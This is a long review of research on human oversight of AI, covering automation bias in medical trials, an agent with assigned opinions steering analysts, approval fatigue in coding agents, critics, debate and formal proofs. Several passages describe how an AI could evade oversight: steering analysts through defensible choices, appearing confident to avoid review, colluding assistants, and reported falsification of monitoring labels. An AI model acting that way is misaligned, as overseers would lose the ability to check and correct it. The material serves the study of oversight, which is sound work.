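Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested that idea with an AI that became less accurate as the experiment went on. They recruited 48 participants in Germany, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had scripted its answers to be right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the last block, the sound and the on-screen picture also came from different recordings, as an extra warning sign.

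Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the sound and rate their confidence first, and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call this second procedure cognitive forcing. It also provided a comparison with unaided answers, which many experiments lack.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first of four blocks to 58% in the last. They never outperformed both the AI alone and people working unaided. In the first block, they did worse than the AI would have done alone, and in the other three they did better than the AI but worse than unaided people.

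Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. In the last block, participants who had first committed to an answer got 52% of their final answers right, about the same as chance, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65% right. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The difference between the groups' patterns was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037), so it is weak evidence that forming a view first does harm, but it doesn't support the hope that doing so protects people.

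The participants' first answers didn't get significantly worse over the four blocks, even with the mismatched pictures. So the people in the forcing group had first given better answers, then abandoned some of them. Their confidence in those first answers fell as the AI disagreed with them more often, and sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

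In any single case, that was a reasonable thing to do. Imagine a physician who is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If they disagree about a heart sound and their errors are independent, the AI is right with probability

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 86%.

A listener who disagrees with the AI should side with it, but she should also count how often they disagree. If the AI were as good as advertised, they would disagree on about two sounds in ten. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they would disagree on about eight. A working system would produce that many disagreements in about one block in 5,500.

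Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked explicitly about changes. A reviewer who judges each output separately can therefore miss a failure that a tally of disagreements would reveal. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers, who see many cases at once, may be better placed to detect malfunctions than a physician treating patients under time pressure.

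The experiment used the same order for everyone, and few systems fail as steadily or as completely as this one did. Participants also heard isolated recordings, without a patient to examine or a history to read. Earlier research found more support for thinking first. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) cites three studies in which people who formed a hypothesis before consulting the AI could use it more appropriately and decide more accurately. The benefit may depend on whether people have good reason to trust their first answer, and the heart-sound participants rated their ability with a stethoscope as middling.

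### Experts on realistic tasks

Ziadeh and Knoche also make the best case that laboratory experiments exaggerate automation bias. Of the studies they collected on AI systems that explain their recommendations, nine found automation bias and four didn't. Five of those that found it had recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks, and given them problems in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested experts, but on tasks that weren't part of their work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias had also tested experts on tasks from their own field.

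Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the apparent bias may come from participants who had no reason to check the AI's recommendations properly. People paid by the task earn more by accepting each suggestion and moving on, whereas an expert responsible for a patient or client has more to gain from checking.

The count is small, and Ziadeh and Knoche didn't set out to measure how common automation bias is. Their subtotals for the nine studies that found bias add up to ten, so at least one study appears to fall into two groups. A study that found no bias may also have been too small to detect it.

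In the medical experiments, wrong advice misled many participants, even though they were mostly qualified doctors looking at images or listening to recordings like those they meet at work. Defenders of the experts can answer that these tasks were realistic only on the surface, since the radiologists knew that no woman would miss her treatment because of their answer, and the physicians listening to recordings couldn't take a pulse.

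Schlicker and colleagues expect worse results in real conditions, since a working physician is tired, hurried and busy with other things. Both sides have a point, because real work raises the stakes of an error and leaves less time to catch it. The most direct way to learn which effect is larger would be to plant errors in real work. Software companies could do this fairly safely if they removed the errors before release, but a hospital would have to make sure no planted error reached a patient.

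The evidence on expertise is also mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found 11 studies that examined whether expertise affects how clinicians act on an AI's recommendations. In four, experts followed the AI's recommendations less often than novices did. The other seven found no clear relationship.

Experts also make the opposite mistake and ignore an AI system that is more accurate than they are. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the median scores for diagnostic reasoning as 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

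These results may be mixed because some advice is easier to check than other advice. An expert can look at a spot that an AI has circled on a scan, but to check a complete diagnosis she has to repeat most of the reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested.

### Reliance and the capability gap

Researchers know how to recognise the errors they plant, and a competent participant usually could too. The radiologists would have rated many of the 12 mislabelled mammograms correctly on their own. The experiments therefore show how far people abandon judgement they already have, which is w in the model above. The argument from the capability gap is mainly about u, the judgement people would have if they ignored the AI.

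Suppose an overseer can find 80% of an AI system's faults unaided, but accepts 60% of its output without examining it. She catches 32% of the faults. If better working conditions cut her unexamined approvals to 20%, she catches 64%. If the system then improves until she can find only 10% of its faults unaided, she catches no more than 10% even when she examines everything. Reducing her automation bias helps much less at that point, because she would miss most of the faults anyway.

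The two quantities are also connected. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, the overseer's overall accuracy in the same model is

wa + (1 − w)u.

Deferring more raises her accuracy whenever a is greater than u, so as the gap widens, a high w eventually becomes sensible deference rather than bias. An experimenter who slipped her a wrong suggestion couldn't tell whether she was biased or deferring sensibly.

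Less experienced participants are a rough proxy for overseers who are less capable than the AI they oversee. The mammogram and aneurysm experiments both suggest that people with weaker judgement defer more. If so, a widening gap would harm oversight in two ways, by lowering u and by raising w. But most studies that compared experts with novices found no clear difference, and the two groups differ in confidence and habits as well as in skill.

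Planted errors also differ from the errors a more capable system would make. Researchers choose planted errors for the experiment, whereas the errors that survive training on human approval are likely to be those that human judges find convincing. Such errors could be harder to catch than any in these experiments. They would also be rarer, so reviewers would have fewer chances to learn that they exist.

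The participants also had easier access to the evidence than many overseers of AI agents do. They could look at the mammogram or replay the heart sound at any time. An engineer who approves an agent's work may see only the agent's own summary of what it did, and checking the evidence could take her hours.

To test the capability gap directly, researchers would have the same people review several systems of increasing ability, each making its own mistakes, and measure how the reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates change. The researchers would need a way to establish the right answers afterwards, even for work the reviewers couldn't judge. Trials of experts who supervise AI agents, such as one Anthropic ran with analysts, come closer to this design than experiments with scripted advice.

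## How experts fare when they supervise AI agents

In October 2026, Anthropic published *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, which reports a trial in which professional analysts worked with an AI agent whose opinions the researchers had set by coin flip. The trial tested what the paper says people usually assume, that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. Under this assumption, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence.

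### An agent with random opinions

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to distinguish causation from correlation. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analysing invented data about a farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advisory service for farms, and its board wanted to know whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The board's threshold was a productivity gain of about 3–4%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

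Before making a recommendation, each analyst faced four decisions with no single right answer. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them | Compare how much each group changed over time |
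| Which farms to cover | The full membership | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight farms | All equally | By how much they produce |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | Discontinue it |

Choices like these can decide the result. Suppose the service raised productivity by 6% on large farms and 1% on small ones, and that large farms are a fifth of the members but grow four fifths of the crop. If the analyst weights farms by production, the average gain is 5%, and the board should extend the service. If she counts every farm equally, the gain is 2%, and the board should discontinue it.

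For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's hidden instructions were to argue honestly for its side, leave the data unaltered and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know that anyone had given the agent a side.

Analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the four analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Under the model used for the mammogram experiment, they adopted the agent's advice in 72% of decisions, compared with 60% for inexperienced radiologists and 37% for very experienced ones. The radiologists, however, had a correct answer to find.

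Many of the analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against it. 凤凰网 reports that this was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed with them. Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference to the agent's influence, though a sample of 50 people is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

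The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation if the agent favoured it, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations just from the sides the agent had taken on the four earlier decisions, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the 86%. The result does make sense, because the recommendation depends largely on decisions the agent had already helped to make, such as what counts as productivity and which farms to include.

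Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's opinions were assigned. Turner thinks this suggests that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully measure its influence.

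### Good work that nobody independently checked

The analysts who followed the agent weren't making mistakes, since both options were defensible and the agent gave honest reasons for the one it favoured. Some may have found those reasons persuasive, as they might have found a colleague's. The trial had no group that heard the same arguments from a person, so it can't show whether an AI agent is more influential than a confident co-worker who speaks first.

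The agent also seems to have improved the work. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. But people weren't randomly assigned to work with or without the agent. All 50 trial participants had one, because the trial compared the effects of opposite leans, and coin flips decided only what the agent favoured. The people who worked without one were a separate group and may have differed in skill or effort. The difference in flaws is large enough that the agent probably caused some of it, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the agent's effect.

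The analysts did not provide an independent opinion on the decisions left to them. In most cases, an analyst who signed a report based on yield per hectare would have signed one based on the other measure of productivity if the coin had landed the other way. A board member who read the signed report would naturally think that an experienced analyst had weighed both measures and preferred yield per hectare. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the analysts had formal authority over the four decisions, while the agent had much of the real authority.

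KIberblick points out that a reviewer who looks only for errors would have found nothing wrong with these choices. An agent with aims that its overseers don't share could therefore take whichever defensible option suited it at each step, without falsifying anything or persuading anyone to accept a bad argument, and the analyst would defend the result as her own. Suppose a company asks analysts to estimate how often one of its models misbehaves, and they use the same model to do the analysis. Whether to count ambiguous cases, which tests to include and how to weight them are all judgement calls, and together they could determine whether the estimate falls below the company's limit for release.

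The trial doesn't show that analysts would have accepted an option they couldn't defend. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't measure how often analysts catch errors or flag correct work as wrong. It tested a single task with invented data and no real farms at stake. The participants knew the methods but were new to agriculture, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

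The 86% could overstate an ordinary agent's influence, because Anthropic told this agent to take sides, and an ordinary agent might argue for its preferences less insistently or not take sides at all. But the agent still had preferences without that instruction. When the researchers ran it without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so its preferences are much more consistent from one user to the next than chance would produce.

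### Several approvals and one model

When organisations doubt one reviewer, they often add more, but this helps much less if all the reviewers consult the same model. Suppose five analysts choose between two equally good options. If each decides independently and is equally likely to choose either, all five agree about 6% of the time. If they use agents that all favour the same option, and follow them as often as the analysts in the trial did, all five agree 47% of the time. A reader of the five reports would take this agreement as strong evidence for an option that was no better than the other. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers warn of such a "false consensus" and of AI safety reviews becoming less independent.

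The same thing can happen with real faults. Suppose three reviewers each approve 20% of bad research plans. If they judge independently, all three approve a bad plan 0.8% of the time. Now suppose they first consult the same AI model, which also misjudges 20% of bad plans, and each reviewer adopts its verdict 72% of the time and judges independently otherwise. All three then approve a bad plan 9.4% of the time, nearly twelve times as often. Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal this increase, because each still approves 20% of bad plans.

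Using agents from different developers might help, but perhaps not by much. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested two coding agents on a question about immigration that many teams of social scientists had also analysed. The social scientists who opposed immigration tended to produce estimates that leaned the way their views would predict. Giving the agents an anti-immigration belief hardly changed their estimates, which went from an average of −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents.

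This steadiness is reassuring to anyone who fears that agents will tell users what they want to hear, but it also means that users contribute less variety. People with different political views make errors in different directions, so their disagreements can reveal that a result depends on its author's assumptions. If they all hand the modelling to agents that ignore those views, the disagreements disappear, and any assumptions the agents share become harder to notice.

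### Checking other people's research

The analysts in Anthropic's trial produced an analysis with an agent's help. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to oversight, in which researchers checked other people's published work. The study randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science article, find errors in its code or data, and propose two robustness checks, which are further calculations that test whether a finding holds up.

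Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. In the AI-led teams, people gave ChatGPT the materials and followed its guidance, but weren't allowed to read the article, data or code themselves.

| Result | No AI (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35) | AI-led (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
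| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-assisted teams did about as well as the teams without AI on most measures, but they found fewer than half as many major errors, which are errors that could affect an article's conclusions. After adjusting for differences between the teams and events, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that having ChatGPT reduced the number of major errors a team found by about one (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). They suggest that some people may have made less effort because they felt the AI shared the responsibility.

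That result is some evidence that AI help made experts worse at finding errors, but much of the gap in major errors came from teams without AI that used the statistics program Stata, which found more than any other group. Of the errors the organisers already knew about, AI-assisted teams missed a slightly larger share than teams without AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment gives much firmer evidence that experts miss most errors in seven hours, with or without AI. On average, the teams missed 85% of the known errors.

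The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are more than two years old and far weaker than the agents of late 2026. The 37% success rate of the AI-led teams is therefore weak evidence of what AI can do now, and Brodeur and colleagues call it a lower bound. The comparison between assisted and unassisted people may be less outdated, because it depends partly on how people divide their attention. It could still come out differently today, because the small number of serious flaws in Anthropic's trial suggests that a current agent might find the major errors itself. The researchers' own search would then matter less.

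### What users of coding agents approve

Evidence from ordinary use comes mostly from Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude Code. The agent originally asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Auto mode replaces the user's screening with a classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous ones. Anthropic developed the mode partly because of approval fatigue, as its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

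Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so a careful user might also approve 97% of them. A test with dangerous commands is more revealing. In Anthropic's results, as relayed by the software vendor Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

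If the testers also rejected 3% of safe commands, which is roughly what a 97% approval rate implies for ordinary users, their d′ would be about 0.9 early in a session and 0.2 after 50 requests, compared with about 3.5 for the careful reviewer in the earlier example. By the end, a tester's approval would be little evidence that a command was safe. If tired testers also rejected fewer safe commands, part of the decline would reflect a higher threshold for objecting rather than a loss of discrimination. The classifier's 89% is hard to judge without its false-alarm rate. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer automatic screening, because team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes.

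Users are much more critical of plans. According to Hyrax, they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and the vendor infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. This is plausible, though a user may also reject a good plan because reading it made her realise she wanted something else.

People also seem to make most of the decisions about what an agent should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The agent took about ten actions per instruction. The trial gives reason for caution about these figures. The choice of method there was also a planning decision, and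 a transcript in which the analyst says "let's use yield per hectare" may make that decision look like hers even if the agent had just talked her into it.

### From approving steps to stepping in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, offers a more favourable interpretation of how users approve agents' actions. It found that experienced users tend to stop reviewing each action, let the agent run and intervene when needed. According to jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the time the agent worked before stopping in its longest runs rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

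Experienced users interrupt agents more often than newer users do, which suggests that they haven't simply stopped paying attention. Supervising by exception can also be sensible, because a person who doesn't approve every file change has more time to watch for the few that matter. Knowledge of the subject seems to help, too. In the 400,000 sessions, Anthropic rated users' expertise by how they framed requests and corrected the agent. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of those led by novices still ended in verified success, compared with 15% of those led by experts. Across all sessions, however, most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, and mastery added only a little more.

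The rise in interruptions could have more mundane explanations. A user who approves each step can object by refusing a request. Once she has turned on automatic approval, interrupting is the main way left to object, so she might interrupt more even if she noticed fewer problems than before. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often. And as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* acknowledges, manual approval was the default, so part of the shift to automatic approval may just be people changing a setting as they get to know the product.

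More important, the figures on interruptions include neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate. An interruption shows only that the user was paying some attention then. The test with dangerous commands measured the hit rate for step-by-step approval, and it was low. People may do better when they choose when to interrupt, or they may interrupt mostly over matters of taste, such as page layout, and miss the double refund.

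Timing is another difficulty. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes three ways to oversee agents: setting their task and permissions beforehand, monitoring them while they work, and reconstructing what they did afterwards. Each has limits, and Data & Society notes that agents act fast and across many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread quickly. A user who interrupts an agent after it has deleted the wrong files is too late. Stepping in therefore works best where the agent's permissions already prevent irreversible actions.

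## Ways to help the judge without altering the brain

External aids are the main alternative to cognitive enhancement. A company can introduce one within weeks, measure whether its reviewers improve, and drop it if they don't. Which aid makes sense depends on why the reviews fail. The refund engineer may be unable to tell that the code pays twice, she may not look closely enough, or she may adopt the agent's opinion instead of forming her own. Many external aids cost very little and address the last two problems, where greater intelligence would help less.

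### Changing the review procedure

The simplest aids change only what reviewers see and when they see it. One is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which is meant to keep their judgement independent. This did not work in the heart-sound trial, because participants abandoned good first answers once the AI disagreed.

Warning signals direct the judge's attention to the outputs that most need a second look. In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested such signals in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and,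 for each case, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three AI models of different families. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the second group's reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is a useful gain for such a small intervention, though the interval runs from almost nothing to about the size of the harm that planted errors did in the team's earlier trial. The trial can't show how much each part of the nudge contributed. The traffic light probably produced most of the gain, since a benchmark score is the same for every case and can't help a doctor decide which recommendation to doubt. But the light is itself a second opinion from AI. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result doesn't show how often three other models would notice a mistake that ChatGPT had made by itself.

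A third procedure gives people the case for both sides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people to answer four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants could question a language model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. Half first read the model's arguments for each answer.

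After consulting the model, participants were right 71% of the time, but they would have scored 75% by copying the answer it gave when asked directly. Those who had read both sides scored 73% and the others 69%, but the overall benefit was not significant. When the model was wrong, people who had read both sides did better. This is encouraging because oversight is most needed in those cases, but the comparison was exploratory and needs repeating.

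In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people far more time, hiring 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers and reasoning, and half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested checks would have been useful to a non-expert, so a better list might have helped.

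After doing their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Offering some participants a bonus of $15 per correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Someone who confirms three minor claims in a wrong answer, for example, may come to trust its conclusion more. More time therefore doesn't guarantee a better check if the reviewer spends it looking for evidence that the answer is right.

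A comparison group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but seeing the AI's answer may bring both weak and strong judges closer to the AI's accuracy. If so, a company that hired or created exceptional judges could waste much of their ability by showing them the AI's answer first.

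The first study also tested participants' reasoning. Accuracy correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25) and with skill at formal logic puzzles (0.15), and not at all with two other reasoning tests. Four questions per person is a noisy measure, which tends to make correlations look weaker than they are. Still, the results don't suggest that these judges mainly lacked general reasoning ability.

### Critics and debaters

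AI critics help judges who can't find faults on their own. A critic reads another system's output and lists possible faults, and the judge checks each one. If the refund engineer's critic reports that two quick presses cause two payments, she can test this even if she would never have thought of it herself.

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), reviews earlier work and reports mixed results so far. OpenAI's CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critic that lists more real faults also tends to list more imaginary ones. The judge then has to tell the two apart, which takes some of the skill and attention she was short of.

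In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and attack each other's arguments. This is meant to give true arguments an advantage, because an opponent can point out a false step that the judge would have missed. Debate also protects the judge's independence, since she hears two opposing cases rather than a single recommendation. Jain and colleagues report that debate has helped only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a text she hasn't read.

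Debate's measured benefit depends on what it is compared with. In several experiments, judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser that researchers had told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Real systems are usually right much more often than that, so a judge can do quite well by simply agreeing with them. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which any scalable oversight method beat a leading model that argued for the answer it chose. One earlier study with weak AI judges found no consistent advantage for debate over this kind of adviser, except when the adviser was wrong.

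Debate had the best results of the oversight games that Engels and colleagues tested, though the success rate was barely above chance. Recchia and colleagues add that the more capable judges in those games may have done better because they already knew the answers, rather than because they assessed the arguments more skilfully. That advantage disappears on questions whose answers no judge knows.

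### Dividing the work by confidence

Jain and colleagues tried giving people only the cases on which an AI rater had low confidence. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed. When that share was above 62%, the AI's verdict stood. People decided the remaining 280 sentences by majority vote.

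| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Several people, by majority | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | 89.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The combination worked because people were right on 71.3% of the difficult sentences, while the AI was right on only 60.5%. The AI's confidence was therefore a useful guide to when people should decide.

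Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of AI assistance with none. Only showing people the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy. Individual accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people shown this evidence scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did no worse than people without help. Adding the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence made people less accurate where the AI was wrong. Showing them two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate, made no difference.

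An assistant can supply facts and leave the conclusion to the judge. But practice may explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more practised raters, the combination reached 90.3% without assistance. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence did harm. A company would have to keep testing whether an aid still helps the people who use it.

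A more serious limit is that nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes. Based on the published percentages, about 125 of the roughly 167 errors left in the best arrangement were on sentences that people never saw. Even perfect human raters would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. An AI system that was trying to hide something could easily avoid review by appearing confident.

The method was also much less effective on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions that included expert knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini, a small model, scored 68.9% alone, and panels of people scored 49.9%. Together they scored 69.3%, a gain over the model alone that was too small to distinguish from chance. The raters were members of the public, and specialists might have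 contributed more.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, but the AI's confidence couldn't be used to identify which ones. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Knowing when to rely on each would have been useful there, because people spotted social manipulation and familiar signs of fraud, while the AI spotted technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations.

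Xu and colleagues also had the AI split questions into parts and pass the parts it was unsure of to people. This helped with long documents but not with detecting deception. When given a conversation in which an AI might be deceiving someone, the model wrote subtasks about the content, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people were never asked to judge that.

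### Who checks the assistant?

A judge who relies on an AI critic has to trust the critic. If she uses another AI to check it, she has to trust that one too, and so on. This regress is the main objection to AI-assisted oversight.

It applies less to faults that the judge can confirm for herself, such as the double refund. But if the critic reports nothing, she can't tell whether the code is sound, the critic missed a fault, or the critic kept quiet about one. The last possibility is plausible. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies from July 2026 of leading models misbehaving, including by falsifying labels used to monitor AI.

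One safeguard is to train the assistant separately, so that it doesn't share an aim with the system it checks. It could be an older, weaker model that people have more reason to trust, though a weak assistant brings back the capability gap. Separate training also doesn't guarantee different weaknesses, and Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. Developers can also reward assistants for exposing each other's errors, but this helps only if the assistants don't cooperate and the judge can follow the dispute.

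Testing assistants on cases with known answers seems the best way to establish trust in them, because the evidence doesn't come from another AI. Anthropic's AuditBench contains 56 language models with hidden behaviours that researchers implanted, so anyone with an auditing tool can count how many it uncovers. An assistant can also take thousands of such tests without tiring, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are easier to measure than a person's.

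A tool that succeeded on all 56 models could plausibly still miss one hidden behaviour in twenty, even among behaviours of the same kind. Researchers can implant only behaviours they have thought of, and an assistant that recognises a test may behave better during it. A company would therefore have to keep adding new kinds of cases, including some built to fool its assistants. Anthropic has built a benchmark of such cases from records of evasive behaviour that exploits blind spots in leading AI monitors.

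### Proofs about software

Machine-checked proofs reduce the need to trust the judge or the assistant, and they can cover software as well as mathematics. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. A small program checks each proof, and if the proof is invalid, the program rejects it and the AI has to try again. People can verify this checker once and use it for every proof.

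Proving properties of real software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026). Reading them at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take 17 years.

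The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Such testing can find crashes but can't rule out others, whereas a proof can cover every input up to a chosen size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 test entry points and all inputs under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a simplified model of a computer with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

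These guarantees are valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors. But a program can exit normally and still refund every customer twice. Ruling out double refunds would take another proof, and a person would still have to check that its formal statement matches what the company meant.

Proofs help the judge most when the goal is short and the argument is long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, but it takes only one to state that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Few programs can be described completely in anything close to one line.

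### Training beyond the supervisor's labels

Another way to depend less on the judge is to train a model so that it ends up more accurate than the labels it learned from. Researchers call this weak-to-strong supervision, and they study it by having a small language model stand in for the human supervisor. The small model labels examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and the researchers measure how much of the gap between them the stronger model has closed:

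share of gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 90% with perfect labels. If the student reaches 81% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 70% of the gap.

A student can outperform its teacher because it already has much of the relevant ability from earlier training, and the teacher's labels mainly show it which ability to use. If the teacher's mistakes are scattered, the student may learn the pattern behind the correct labels and ignore the mistakes. But it may also learn consistent mistakes, as a reward model does, because they form a pattern too.

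Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compares human researchers with AI agents on the problem. Two humans spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a test of judging which of two chat replies is better. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97. Their best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code.

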